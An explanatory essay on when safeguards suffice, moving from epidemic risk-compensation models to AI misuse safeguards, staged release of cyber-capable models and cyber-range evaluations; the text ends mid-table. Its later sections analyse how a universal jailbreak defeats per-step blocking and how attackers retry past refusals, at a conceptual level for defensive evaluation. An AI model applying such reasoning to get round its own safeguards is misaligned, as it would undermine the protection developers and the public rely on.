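*Behavioral Responses to Epidemics in an Online Experiment* (Chen, Griffith and colleagues, 2013) changed the cost of a precaution to see how people responded, which researchers can't easily do in a real epidemic. The experiment was a 45-round game with two groups of 53 players, and each group faced its own outbreak. In every round, healthy players saw what share of their group had been infected in the previous round and chose whether to protect themselves. Protection worked perfectly but lasted only one round.

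A healthy player earned 0.6 points per round without protection, and an infected player earned 0.1 points per round for the four rounds the infection lasted. Protection cost 0.35 points in one group and 0.45 in the other. Players received a gift card worth one dollar per point.

Players protected themselves more when more of the others were infected, and this response grew stronger over time. A rise of 10 percentage points in reported infections made a healthy player 4 to 5 points more likely to choose protection in round 10, and 22 to 23 points more likely by the end. Players offered protection at the lower price were about 20 points more likely to choose it in most of the analyses. The researchers assigned players to the two prices at random, but ran only one outbreak at each price. They also did not set the number of infections, which depended on the players' own choices.

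Some results fit poorly with the idea that players simply compared costs and benefits. Most players did not switch to protection at a fixed level of infection. Players were more careful if they had often been infected after taking a risk, even though they learned nothing new about the rules from that experience. The chance of choosing protection fell by 12 to 16 percentage points every ten rounds when only 10% of players were infected, but rose by about 9 points when half were.

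The players could have eliminated the disease at any time after the fourth round if every healthy player had chosen protection for up to four rounds in a row. They never did, and the disease settled at a lasting level in both groups.

### Why voluntary compliance may fall short

In *Individually optimal choices can be collectively disastrous in COVID-19 disease control*, Stoddard, Van Egeren and colleagues (2021) also modeled when a person who cares only about their own outcome would refuse a measure such as a mask or vaccine. They found that refusing is rational in a wide range of cases, under much the same conditions as in Liu and colleagues' later model.

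Complying can be rational too. With 2% of people infected and a measure that is 50% effective, complying is worthwhile if its burden is at most about 1% of the perceived harm of an infection. Stoddard and colleagues argue that realistic estimates of the danger would make compliance rational for most people. But people choose based on the danger and burden they perceive.

They then calculated how many people must comply to suppress COVID-19 after a full return to normal life, assuming an R0 of 5.7. At least 80% must comply even with the most effective measures. If 80% of people use a perfect measure, an infected person who doesn't use it can still infect about 1.1 of the other 20% on average, ignoring existing immunity. A 65% effective measure could also suppress the disease, but their assumptions imply that more than 90% of people would have to use it. A 50% effective measure would fail even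 if everyone complied.

In this calculation, people never change their minds about complying. The players became less cautious when infections were low, which suggests that such high compliance would be hard to sustain once infections fell.

### When a protection leads people to take more risks

People take precautions against a disease, but they may take fewer when a new protection reduces the danger. *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses* (Dasaratha, 2022) studies this risk compensation in people's choice of how much to meet each other, and examines when in an outbreak it is strong enough to make a protection counterproductive.

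People in his model choose how active to be at each moment. Activity q, such as going to work or seeing friends, has a value of q − aq², so each additional outing is worth less than the one before. Without a disease, people choose an activity level of 1/(2a). During an outbreak, those who have not yet recovered choose

q = 1 / [2a + CβSI/(S + I)]

where C is the cost of an infection, β is the chance that a meeting with an infected person passes on the disease, and S and I are the shares of people who are susceptible and infected. People don't know whether they are already infected, which is why the risk is multiplied by S/(S + I), the chance that they are still susceptible.

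Dasaratha's "high infection risk" condition holds when

CβSI/(S + I) > 2a

The expected harm from meeting people is now large enough to more than double the denominator of the formula for q, so people who have not recovered are less than half as active as normal.

The halfway point matters because a meeting takes two people. Suppose a measure makes each meeting 1% less risky. If people are at exactly half their normal activity, each becomes about 0.5% more active, so the number of meetings rises by about 1% and cancels out the benefit. If they are less active than that, meetings increase by more than 1%, and the measure leads to more infections. Dasaratha proves that under the same condition, making the disease slightly less harmful increases the total harm from new infections, so a treatment that makes the illness milder could backfire for a time.

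The condition requires a severe disease, many infected people and a high R0. At half of normal activity, people who have not recovered meet each other only a quarter as often. If R0 is below 4, an infected person then infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak would start to shrink before people became that cautious.

Dasaratha tested an R0 of 2.5, for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, and 7, for the later Delta variant. He assumed that an infection lasts 14 days and is as bad as losing six months of normal activity. The condition never held at 2.5, but at 7 it held near and after the peak. He reports the same contrast when an infection is as bad as losing anywhere from three to twelve months. Solving his equations with the six-month value gives the following approximate figures, which do not appear in his paper.

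| | R0 of 2.5 | R0 of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people infected at the peak | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Share infected at which the condition starts to hold | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| Activity at the peak, relative to normal | 68% | 40% |
| Immediate change in new infections if a measure halves transmission at the peak | −29% | +2% |

If people didn't change their behaviour, the measure in the last row would halve new infections. By becoming more active, people offset part of that reduction when R0 is 2.5 and all of it when R0 is 7. Early in an outbreak, when few people are infected and activity is close to normal, the measure would have nearly its full effect at either R0. Dasaratha concludes that masks can work alone when infections are rare, but that measures introduced near the peak of a severe outbreak should come with restrictions or campaigns that keep people apart.

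Visits to US shops fell to about 40% of their earlier level in April 2020, whereas Dasaratha's model rules out a fall below half for a disease with an R0 of 2.5. The comparison is rough because people also meet at home and at work, where contact may have fallen less. The true R0 may also have been higher, since models that ignore behaviour underestimate it. The R0 estimates for Santiago, 1.9 and 4.2, lie on either side of the minimum of 4 needed to meet the condition, so it can be hard to tell whether a real outbreak could have met it.

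### Why the two models give different answers

Dasaratha agrees with Liu and colleagues that people become more careful as a disease becomes more dangerous. In both models, this caution can cause a more contagious disease to infect fewer people. They disagree about what happens when someone adds a protection, partly because the people in their models have different choices.

The only choice people have in Liu and colleagues' model is whether to wear a mask. Wearers don't respond to feeling safer by going out more, so the mask keeps its full effect for each of them. The population can respond to lower risk only if some people stop wearing masks. In Dasaratha's model, everyone who has not recovered can become a little more active as soon as meetings become a little safer. The measure in that model also comes from outside, for instance from a government, whereas in Liu and colleagues' model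 the measure is the precaution people choose.

The models also cover different periods. Dasaratha calculates how many people are catching the disease at a given moment in an outbreak that eventually ends because recovered people stay immune. Liu and colleagues study the long run in a population that keeps losing its immunity. A measure could increase new infections for a few weeks around the peak and still reduce the total over the whole outbreak, but Dasaratha's condition can't be used to determine whether it would.

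People may put on a mask because an outbreak frightens them and then visit a crowded shop because the mask makes them feel safe. The overall effect of the mask then depends on how much protection it gives compared with the extra exposure. Espinoza, Chen and colleagues modelled this trade-off for vaccines (*The impact of risk compensation adaptive behavior on the final epidemic size*, 2025). They found that if vaccinated people take more risks, vaccination can make an epidemic smaller or larger, depending on how effective the vaccine is. Highly protective vaccines reduce this problem, but weak ones may need other measures alongside them.

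Modest measures are therefore the easiest for extra risk-taking to undo. The data from 2020 show that people responded strongly to danger, mainly by staying away from each other, which supports the first step in Liu and colleagues' argument. But people who respond to danger can also take more risks when a measure makes them feel safer, and the data on shop visits and deaths don't show how much of the measure's benefit people lost this way.

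## When a safeguard is worth using and when it is enough

Even if nobody takes extra risks because of a safeguard, it may be too weak for the harm it guards against. In the epidemic model, when the disease spread faster, people would choose to wear less effective masks, but ending the outbreak required more effective ones. The same difference between a safeguard worth using and one that is enough appears for almost any harm with a probability and a size, whether or not it spreads from person to person.

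### The two thresholds in general form

Suppose a harm of size S has a probability p of happening in a year, so the expected harm is pS a year. A safeguard with effectiveness e removes epS of this and leaves a residual harm of (1 − e)pS. The safeguard costs c a year, and society tolerates an expected harm of T a year.

The safeguard is worth using if it removes more harm than it costs:

e > c / (pS)

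It is enough if the residual harm is no greater than the tolerated harm:

e ≥ 1 − T / (pS)

As S grows, the adoption threshold, c/(pS), falls towards zero, while the sufficiency threshold, 1 − T/(pS), rises towards 100%. The table shows both thresholds when the probability is 1% a year, the safeguard costs $2 million a year and the tolerated harm is $1 million a year.

| Harm size | Expected harm per year | Worth using above | Enough from | Residual harm per year if 50% effective |
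|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | never | 0% | $0.5 million |
| $300 million | $3 million | 67% | 67% | $1.5 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 20% | 90% | $5 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | 2% | 99% | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 0.2% | 99.9% | $500 million |

For a harm of $100 million, the expected harm is already tolerable, and even a perfect safeguard would cost twice what it saved. The two thresholds are equal at a harm of $300 million, where the expected harm equals the cost of the safeguard plus the tolerated harm. Up to that level, any safeguard worth using is also enough. As the harm grows further, more and more safeguards are worth using but not enough. For a harm of $100 billion, a safeguard that is 50% effective saves 250 times its cost but still leaves an expected harm 500 times what society tolerates.

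The sufficiency threshold rises only because T stays the same while the harm grows. Tolerating $1 million a year in expected harm means accepting a $1 billion harm once in 1,000 years, but a $100 billion harm only once in 100,000 years. If society accepted either harm once in 1,000 years, a 90% effective safeguard would be enough in both cases, but society would then be tolerating a hundred times as much expected harm from the larger one. People usually want to tolerate less expected harm when each event is larger, especially if society might not recover from it.

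*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument around a tolerated level of this kind. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The paper's hypothetical developer must show that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant stays below a threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. If the developer cannot show this, it does not release the assistant, however much harm the safeguards would have prevented.

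A weaker safeguard can also be enough if society reduces the potential damage. Clymer and colleagues give the example of using AI to find and repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If such work cut a harm of $100 billion to $1 billion, a safeguard on the AI model would need to be 90% effective instead of 99.9%.

### When effectiveness rises with the harm

The table assumes that a safeguard works equally well against small and large harms. If it works better against large ones, the residual harm may grow more slowly or could even shrink. For a given probability, it shrinks only if the harm grows more slowly than the failure rate falls, where the failure rate, 1 − e, is the fraction of expected harm that gets past the safeguard.

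Suppose that a safeguard is 90% effective against a harm of $1 billion and 99% effective against a harm of $100 billion, and that each harm has the same 1% probability per year. The safeguard is just enough against the smaller harm, leaving an expected harm of $1 million a year. Against the larger harm, it leaves $10 million a year, because the failure rate is ten times lower but the harm is a hundred times greater. The safeguard would have to be 99.9% effective against the larger harm to keep the expected harm at $1 million a year.

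Effectiveness figures make improvements to a safeguard hard to judge. Raising effectiveness from 50% to 90% cuts the remaining harm fivefold, while raising it from 90% to 99% cuts it tenfold, even though the second increase looks much smaller.

Graver harms may also be less likely to begin with. If the $100 billion harm had a probability of 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the 99% effective safeguard would leave an expected loss of $1 million a year and would be enough. This would be because the harm was less likely, since the safeguard would be no more effective than before.

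A safeguard can therefore do better against graver harms and still leave more harm remaining. To know whether the remaining harm falls, we need a reason for the safeguard to improve and an estimate of how fast it improves. One possible reason is that people spend more on safeguards as the danger grows.

### Spending more as the danger grows

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with that from Covid-19. During the pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP through reduced economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI is at least as high, so comparable spending might be worthwhile. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each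 person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones acknowledges that the analogy has many limits and that 4% may not have been the right amount to spend on Covid-19.

In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of human extinction. The catastrophe either happens at the end of ten years or does not happen at all. If people spend a share s of GDP on safety in each of those years, the remaining risk is

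δ = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(10s)]

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, which Jones first sets to 1%. Two parameters describe how effective the spending is. The parameter φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the share of that removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would remove.

Jones assumes that safety spending can remove at most half of the total risk, and that spending one year's GDP, spread over a decade at 10% of GDP a year, removes half of that half, or a quarter of the total. Two years' GDP would then remove three eighths. Nobody has measured what safety spending on this scale would achieve.

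People in the model spend on protection until one more dollar would be worth more to them as consumption. The table gives the results for several cases. The share of risk removed corresponds to effectiveness, e.

| Case | Optimal spending per year, share of GDP | Share of risk removed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 22% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 1% | 15.8% | 33% | 0.67% |
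| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 40% | 1.20% |
| Initial risk of 1%, less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 7% | 0.93% |
| Initial risk of 1%, one future generation counted | 29.5% | 44% | 0.56% |

When the initial risk doubles from 1% to 2%, people spend more on protection, but its failure rate falls only from 67% to 60%, so the remaining risk rises from 0.67% to 1.20%. More spending could not bring it back to 0.67%, because protection can remove at most half of the 2%, which leaves a risk of at least 1%.

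This comparison doubles the probability of the catastrophe and keeps its size the same, while the last row of the table changes the size. Jones's main results give no weight to future generations. If people count one future generation of the same size as the present one, with twice as much remaining life per person, the loss from extinction triples. They then spend almost twice as much, which lowers the probability of extinction from 0.67% to 0.56%. But because the loss is three times as large, the expected harm is about two and a half times what it was.

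The difference between a safeguard that is worth using and one that is enough is clearest when spending is less effective. In that case, Jones finds it optimal to spend 7.2% of GDP every year for ten years, although this removes only 7% of the risk. The remaining risk of 0.93% is three times the Covid-19 mortality risk he starts with. At his optimum, further protection would cost more than it is worth, but the remaining risk may be far above what society would tolerate.

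Jones also works out when it is best to spend nothing. This happens, approximately, if

ξ × number of years × W < 1

where W is the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At a risk of 1%, W is about 0.6 and the left side is 3, so spending is well worthwhile. At a risk of 0.1%, it is 0.3 and people should spend nothing. The condition implies an adoption threshold for ξ of about 17% at a risk of 1% and about 8% at a risk of 2%. Doubling the danger halves the threshold, as it does in the general formula.

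Because the true values are so uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1 and ξ from 0 to 0.99. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33%, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, the share of simulations in which spending nothing was best fell to 13%, and average spending rose to 21% of GDP.

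In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari questions the parallel with the pandemic. The costs of fighting Covid-19 were well defined, but it is less clear what investing in AI safety would involve. Most proposals would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. Lashkari suggests another comparison with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

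These objections mainly concern φ and ξ. People may well value their lives equally whether the threat is a virus or an AI system. But people in 2020 knew that staying at home would protect them, and no equally well-understood precaution exists against extinction from AI. Evidence from the pandemic can therefore help estimate how much protection would be worth, but not how much protection a given amount of spending would buy.

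### Harms that take many steps

A safeguard could also be more effective against graver harms without any extra spending, if those harms take more steps, because each step gives it another chance to stop the attack. Sending a fraudulent email takes only a few steps, but an attacker who wants to black out a region has to break into a power company, gain wider access to its network, reach the machines that control the supply and shut them down.

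Suppose that an attack has n steps, that the attacker needs an AI model's help with every one of them, and that the safeguard blocks each step with a probability of 20%. The blocks are independent, and one block ends the attempt. The failure rate of the safeguard is then

0.8^n

About 51% of attempts get through if the attack has three steps, 11% if it has ten and 1% if it has 20. A safeguard that looks weak at each step therefore stops almost 99% of attempts at a 20-step attack. This is the best reason to expect modest safeguards to do well against severe harms, and it does not depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

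The failure rate must still fall as fast as the harm grows. If the safeguard blocks each step with probability b, the number of additional steps needed to offset a k-fold larger harm is

ln k / −ln(1 − b)

Offsetting a harm 100 times larger takes about 21 more steps when b is 20%, seven when b is 50%, and 90 when b is 5%.

Graver attacks may not have so many extra steps. An attacker who has written a program to damage one company's computers may be able to use it against a thousand others without further help from a model. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, including two in which criminals lock a company's files and threaten to publish its data. In one, the criminals want an average ransom of about $100,000 from a small company. In the other, they want about $1 million from a large company. In both, they exploit a weakness in internet-facing software, copy the data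 and encrypt the files. A large company has better defences, but the tenfold larger ransom does not require more steps or different ones.

Murray and colleagues break down attacks with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that groups attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving through it and taking data out. The catalogue covers attacks from simple ones by beginners to complex ones by states. An attacker may use a tactic several times, so a complex attack can have more than 14 steps, but 21 additional steps would still be a lot.

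An attacker may also be able to try again after a block. If they get two independent tries at each step, the safeguard has only a 4% chance of blocking both. About 44% of 20-step attacks then succeed, instead of 1%, and offsetting a hundredfold larger harm takes about 113 more steps. The many-steps argument is therefore much stronger for safeguards that make it harder to try again, for instance by closing the attacker's account, than for those that only refuse a request.

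### When one bypass opens every step

The calculation fails completely if a single trick defeats the safeguard at every step. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on any request, so the safeguard no longer hinders an attacker who has one, however many steps the attack takes.

Suppose that 5% of attackers have a universal jailbreak and the safeguard has a 20% chance of blocking each of the others at each step. The table compares this with the case where no attacker has a universal jailbreak.

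| Steps in the attack | Attempts that get through if nobody has a universal jailbreak | Attempts that get through if 5% of attackers have one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 54% |
| 10 | 11% | 15% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 6.1% |
| 24 | 0.5% | 5.4% |

The jailbreak hardly matters for short attacks, because so many attempts succeed anyway, but it accounts for nearly all the successes in long ones. Consider a harm that is a hundred times larger and takes 24 steps instead of three. The 21 extra steps would offset its size if nobody had a jailbreak. If 5% of attackers can bypass everything, the safeguard's failure rate falls only about tenfold, so the residual harm is about ten times larger. Adding steps can never make this safeguard more than 95% effective, whereas the $100 billion harm in the first table requires 99.9%.

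A developer who tested the safeguard one step at a time could easily miss this. The developer would find that it blocks about a fifth of requests, and might multiply the chances of getting past each step to conclude that long attacks almost never succeed. To check that conclusion, the developer would have to find out whether people who get past one step are more likely to get past the next.

A stronger model can also shorten an attack by doing in one request what used to take several, which gives the safeguard fewer chances to intervene. Cutting a 20-step attack to ten steps raises the share of successful attempts from about 1% to 11%, even if the safeguard is just as effective at each remaining step. Each step removed increases the residual harm by a quarter.

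Only steps for which the attacker needs the AI model count towards n. In the models of Murray and colleagues, some steps depend mainly on the victim. They asked a language model to play five security experts and estimate how much AI would help with each part of an attack on a small company. The simulated experts expected little help with moving between well-separated parts of a network, or with persuading victims to pay. A safeguard on an AI model has little to block at such steps, so only three or four steps of a ten-step attack could count towards n.

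### Step-by-step estimates of misuse

Murray and colleagues set out the small-company attack in detail, first for criminals who make little or no use of AI. They assume 10 groups of about ten people each, with each group making 200 attempts a year. An attempt has to succeed at 11 of the 14 tactics. Two of these are preparations that the model counts as certain, and the most likely chances of success at the other nine range from 50% to 90%. Multiplied together, they give the whole attack a 6.4% chance. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery and not for the ransom. The expected harm is

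10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As the many-steps argument predicts, the nine uncertain steps already stop almost 94% of attempts between them, although no single step stops more than half. But these obstacles come from the victims' own defences and the difficulty of the task, and stronger AI can lower them. The simulated experts put the most likely chance of breaking in at 60% without AI, 66% with the best AI of October 2025, and 77% with AI that solves every task in the tests that Murray and colleagues used. For gaining wider powers inside the network, the corresponding estimates are 70%, 76% and 82%. With the strongest AI, about 50% more attempts would get past these two steps than without AI.

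The effect can be more abrupt in other attacks. The simulated experts judged that the AI of October 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated break-ins at large power companies, but that AI able to solve every test task probably could. One difficult step had held back the whole attack. In many of the nine models, AI also increases the number of attackers and attempts, so a safeguard could reduce harm by keeping people from trying as well as by blocking attacks already under way.

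Murray and colleagues do not include safeguards on AI models in their estimates. They assume that attackers have full access to what a model can do, because jailbreaks still worked on leading models at the time of writing. They explain that safeguards could be added later by multiplying the rest of the estimate by the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. This would treat the safeguard as acting once, on the attack as a whole.

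*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, instead treats access as part of one step. In its model, the chance of successfully creating and using malicious software is the chance of getting access to the necessary AI capabilities multiplied by the chance of success with that access. One could split other steps in the same way.

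How much a safeguard helps depends heavily on whether one jailbreak is enough for the whole attack. Suppose that attackers need AI at nine steps and have an 80% chance of getting past the safeguard each time they have to try. The safeguard stops 20% of attacks if one jailbreak gives access for all nine steps, but 87% if attackers need a new and independent way in at each step. Which figure is right depends on how attackers actually get past safeguards, so an estimate of the damage can't settle it.

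Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how much time they add to an attack. They consider attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the damage from a success. The chance of success depends on how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer pays testers to get past the safeguards and records how long they take to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Some attackers give up before they succeed because of the extra time.

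This method also favours the defender when a harm takes many requests. Suppose that attackers are willing to spend 30 extra days on average and are equally likely to give up on any day. If the safeguard adds one day per request, about 72% will persist through ten requests but only 4% through 100. If they can instead spend ten days finding a universal jailbreak and then ask anything they like, 72% will persist in either case, because the delay depends on how long the jailbreak takes to find rather than on the number of requests.

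But long attacks also give the defender time to respond after a bypass. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly made all of a developer's safeguards useless. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the tolerated level, because attackers still needed time to finish their work. The hypothetical developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it could act in time. If attackers could cause the harm within a few days, a month would be too long. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast attacks as an open problem and say that harms requiring only a few requests are difficult to cover with this kind of safety case.

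Their calculation subtracts the risk that would exist if the developer did not release the assistant, because a safeguard on a model can only remove the harm that the model adds. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

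If a safeguard removed half of the increase, the risk would be 0.9% a year. Assuming each epidemic kills exactly 100,000 people, that would prevent an expected 600 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, the safeguard would be worth using even if it cost almost $6 billion a year. But the risk would still be three times what it was without the new capabilities.

A large change at one step may also matter less than it seems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found that language models improved people's laboratory work fivefold. Taken at face value, this forecast implies that removing the entire improvement with a safeguard would only halve the likelihood. The forecasters may have treated such a result partly as a sign of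 what AI could do at other steps, in which case protecting the laboratory step alone would reduce the likelihood even less.

All these estimates are very uncertain, and the uncertainty affects the two thresholds differently. For the attacks on small companies, the simulated experts estimated expected harm with the best AI of October 2025 at about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year, leaving out the highest and lowest 5%. Nine human experts gave much higher estimates of AI's effect on these attacks than the simulated experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

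Suppose a safeguard against these attacks costs $2 million a year. It is worth using if it is more than 23% effective at the low end of the range, or more than 0.1% effective at the high end. Anyone who accepts the range can therefore approve a safeguard that is 30% effective without knowing the true figure. But if society tolerates only $10 million of expected harm, it needs no safeguard at the low end and one that is 99.4% effective at the high end. Murray and colleagues add that their method may not properly capture rare attacks with catastrophic damage. If so, the expected harm and the effectiveness needed would be higher still.

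## Staged release as protection against misuse

Staged release protects people by giving defenders time. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software is as useful to the software's maintainers as to attackers. If the maintainers can use the model first, they can fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers have a comparable model. OpenAI, a US developer, staged the release of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months because it feared misuse. The models developers held back in 2026 could break into computer networks, so they are a better test of whether staged release does more against graver harms.

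### What a head start is worth

Suppose that a model has found a number of flaws, and that defenders repair them at a steady rate k per month. The share still open after t months is

exp(−kt)

After three months, 55% of the flaws are still open if k is 0.2, and 17% if k is 0.6. If every flaw would cause the same expected harm, the head start is 45% effective at the slower rate and 83% effective at the faster one.

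| Head start | Still open if k = 0.2 | Still open if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 55% |
| 2 months | 67% | 30% |
| 3 months | 55% | 17% |
| 6 months | 30% | 3% |
| 12 months | 9% | 0.1% |

The formula does not include the size of the harm, so giving defenders a head start removes the same fraction of a severe threat as of a minor one, unless they repair severe flaws faster. They may well do so, because they have more reason to hurry. The extra benefit would then come from people adopting protection in response to danger, as with masks.

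If repairs don't speed up, only a longer head start can make up for a larger harm. A harm 100 times larger requires a head start 4.6/k months longer, which is 23 months at the slower rate and almost eight at the faster one.

Defenders who can't work faster can still choose what to repair first. Suppose a team faces 1,000 flaws, of which 150 are severe, and can repair 150 a month. If it repairs them in random order, it will fix about 45% of the severe flaws in three months, whereas it could fix all of them in the first month by starting with them. Starting with the severe flaws makes the same staff far more effective against those flaws than against the rest, but only if they can tell which flaws are severe and there are few enough to repair in time.

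Repairing most flaws may also stop fewer attacks than the percentages suggest, because an attacker needs only one way in. If each flaw has a 17% chance of still being open, a network with three flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, is exposed 42% of the time, and one with ten is exposed 84% of the time. Extra flaws therefore help the attacker, unlike the extra steps in the many-steps calculation, which help the defender.

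### What defenders repaired with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It judged that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and did not release the model to the public. The project's first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers. When one of them fixes a flaw, the fix also protects everyone who uses that software, so a small group of early users can protect many other people.

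Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported the first results six weeks later. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most severe levels. Several were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

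Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Repairs to these projects were much slower.

| Flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
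| Of these, repaired | 75 |

The 530 include some flaws that Anthropic reported without checking, at the maintainers' request. Anthropic had confirmed another 827 but had not yet reported them. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Anthropic writes that a high or critical flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, which is hard to reconcile with maintainers having repaired only 75 of 530 (14%). If Anthropic had reported the flaws evenly over the six weeks since the launch, and each had taken two weeks to patch, maintainers would have repaired about two thirds of them. The average probably covers only the flaws that maintainers had already repaired. If reporting was even, 14% corresponds to a k of about 0.2, the slower of the two rates in the model. The true rate may be higher, since Anthropic believes it missed some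 repairs and expected many more to follow soon.

Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic released a tool that let business customers scan for flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, and within three weeks they had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these firms fixing their own software, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. The volunteers are like people asked to wear a mask that mainly protects others, because their repairs mostly benefit other people.

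These figures suggest that repair speed depends on who has to do the work. They don't show whether it depends on how serious the flaw is, because Anthropic gives no repair time for lesser flaws. A better test would be whether firms repair flaws that criminals are already exploiting against other organisations faster than equally serious flaws that nobody has yet exploited. Firms that have seen a competitor attacked have the clearest reason to hurry. If even they were no quicker, there would be little reason to think that staged release works better against severe harms.

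A patch also protects nobody until users install it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. By convention, people who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after a patch appears, whichever comes sooner, to give users time to update.

Comparable models arrived before 90 days had passed. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that within weeks the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that by 11 June OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5, and sceptics of Anthropic's warnings were pointing out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.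 Anthropic wrote in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such models. It released Fable 5 to the public in June, about two months after the launch of Glasswing.

After a head start of two months, 67% of known flaws are still open at the slower rate and 30% at the faster one. The safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 lengthened the real head start to the extent that they kept attackers from using those models. Competition between developers could make the next head start shorter.

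### GPT-6 Astra: holding back an ability

OpenAI held back some of its next model's capabilities. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. A model reaches this level if it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

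OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating, the first OpenAI had given at this level. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. It released the model to the public on 3 September, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as much stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

At first, only a small group of testers had full access to the model's cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies in an OpenAI programme for trusted users. OpenAI planned to watch how these testers used the model and then admit more defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue.

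Outsiders could not use the model that Anthropic's partners had, whereas the public could use Astra almost as soon as the testers could. The testers' head start therefore lasted only as long as the safeguards on the public version worked. An attacker who got past those safeguards on the first day would have had the same abilities as the testers, before any of the flaws had been fixed.

The safeguards also slow defenders. OpenAI expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate security work. In the head-start model, this lowers k for every organisation outside the group of testers, including many that attackers might target.

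### How fast attack ability grew

AISI measures how well AI models can attack computer networks by testing them on simulated networks called "cyber ranges". In April 2026, it tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from the first survey of the network to a complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

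The Last Ones was weakly defended and contained a route that its builders had planted for models to find. AISI then worked for five months with the security firm SpecterOps on a harder range, Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy follows many recommended security practices and has no planted route, and that the NCSC reviewed its design. AISI published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

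| | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6 Sol, December | GPT-6 Astra, December | GPT-6.2 Astra, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | The Last Ones, weakly defended | Zero Energy, hardened | Zero Energy, hardened | Zero Energy, hardened |
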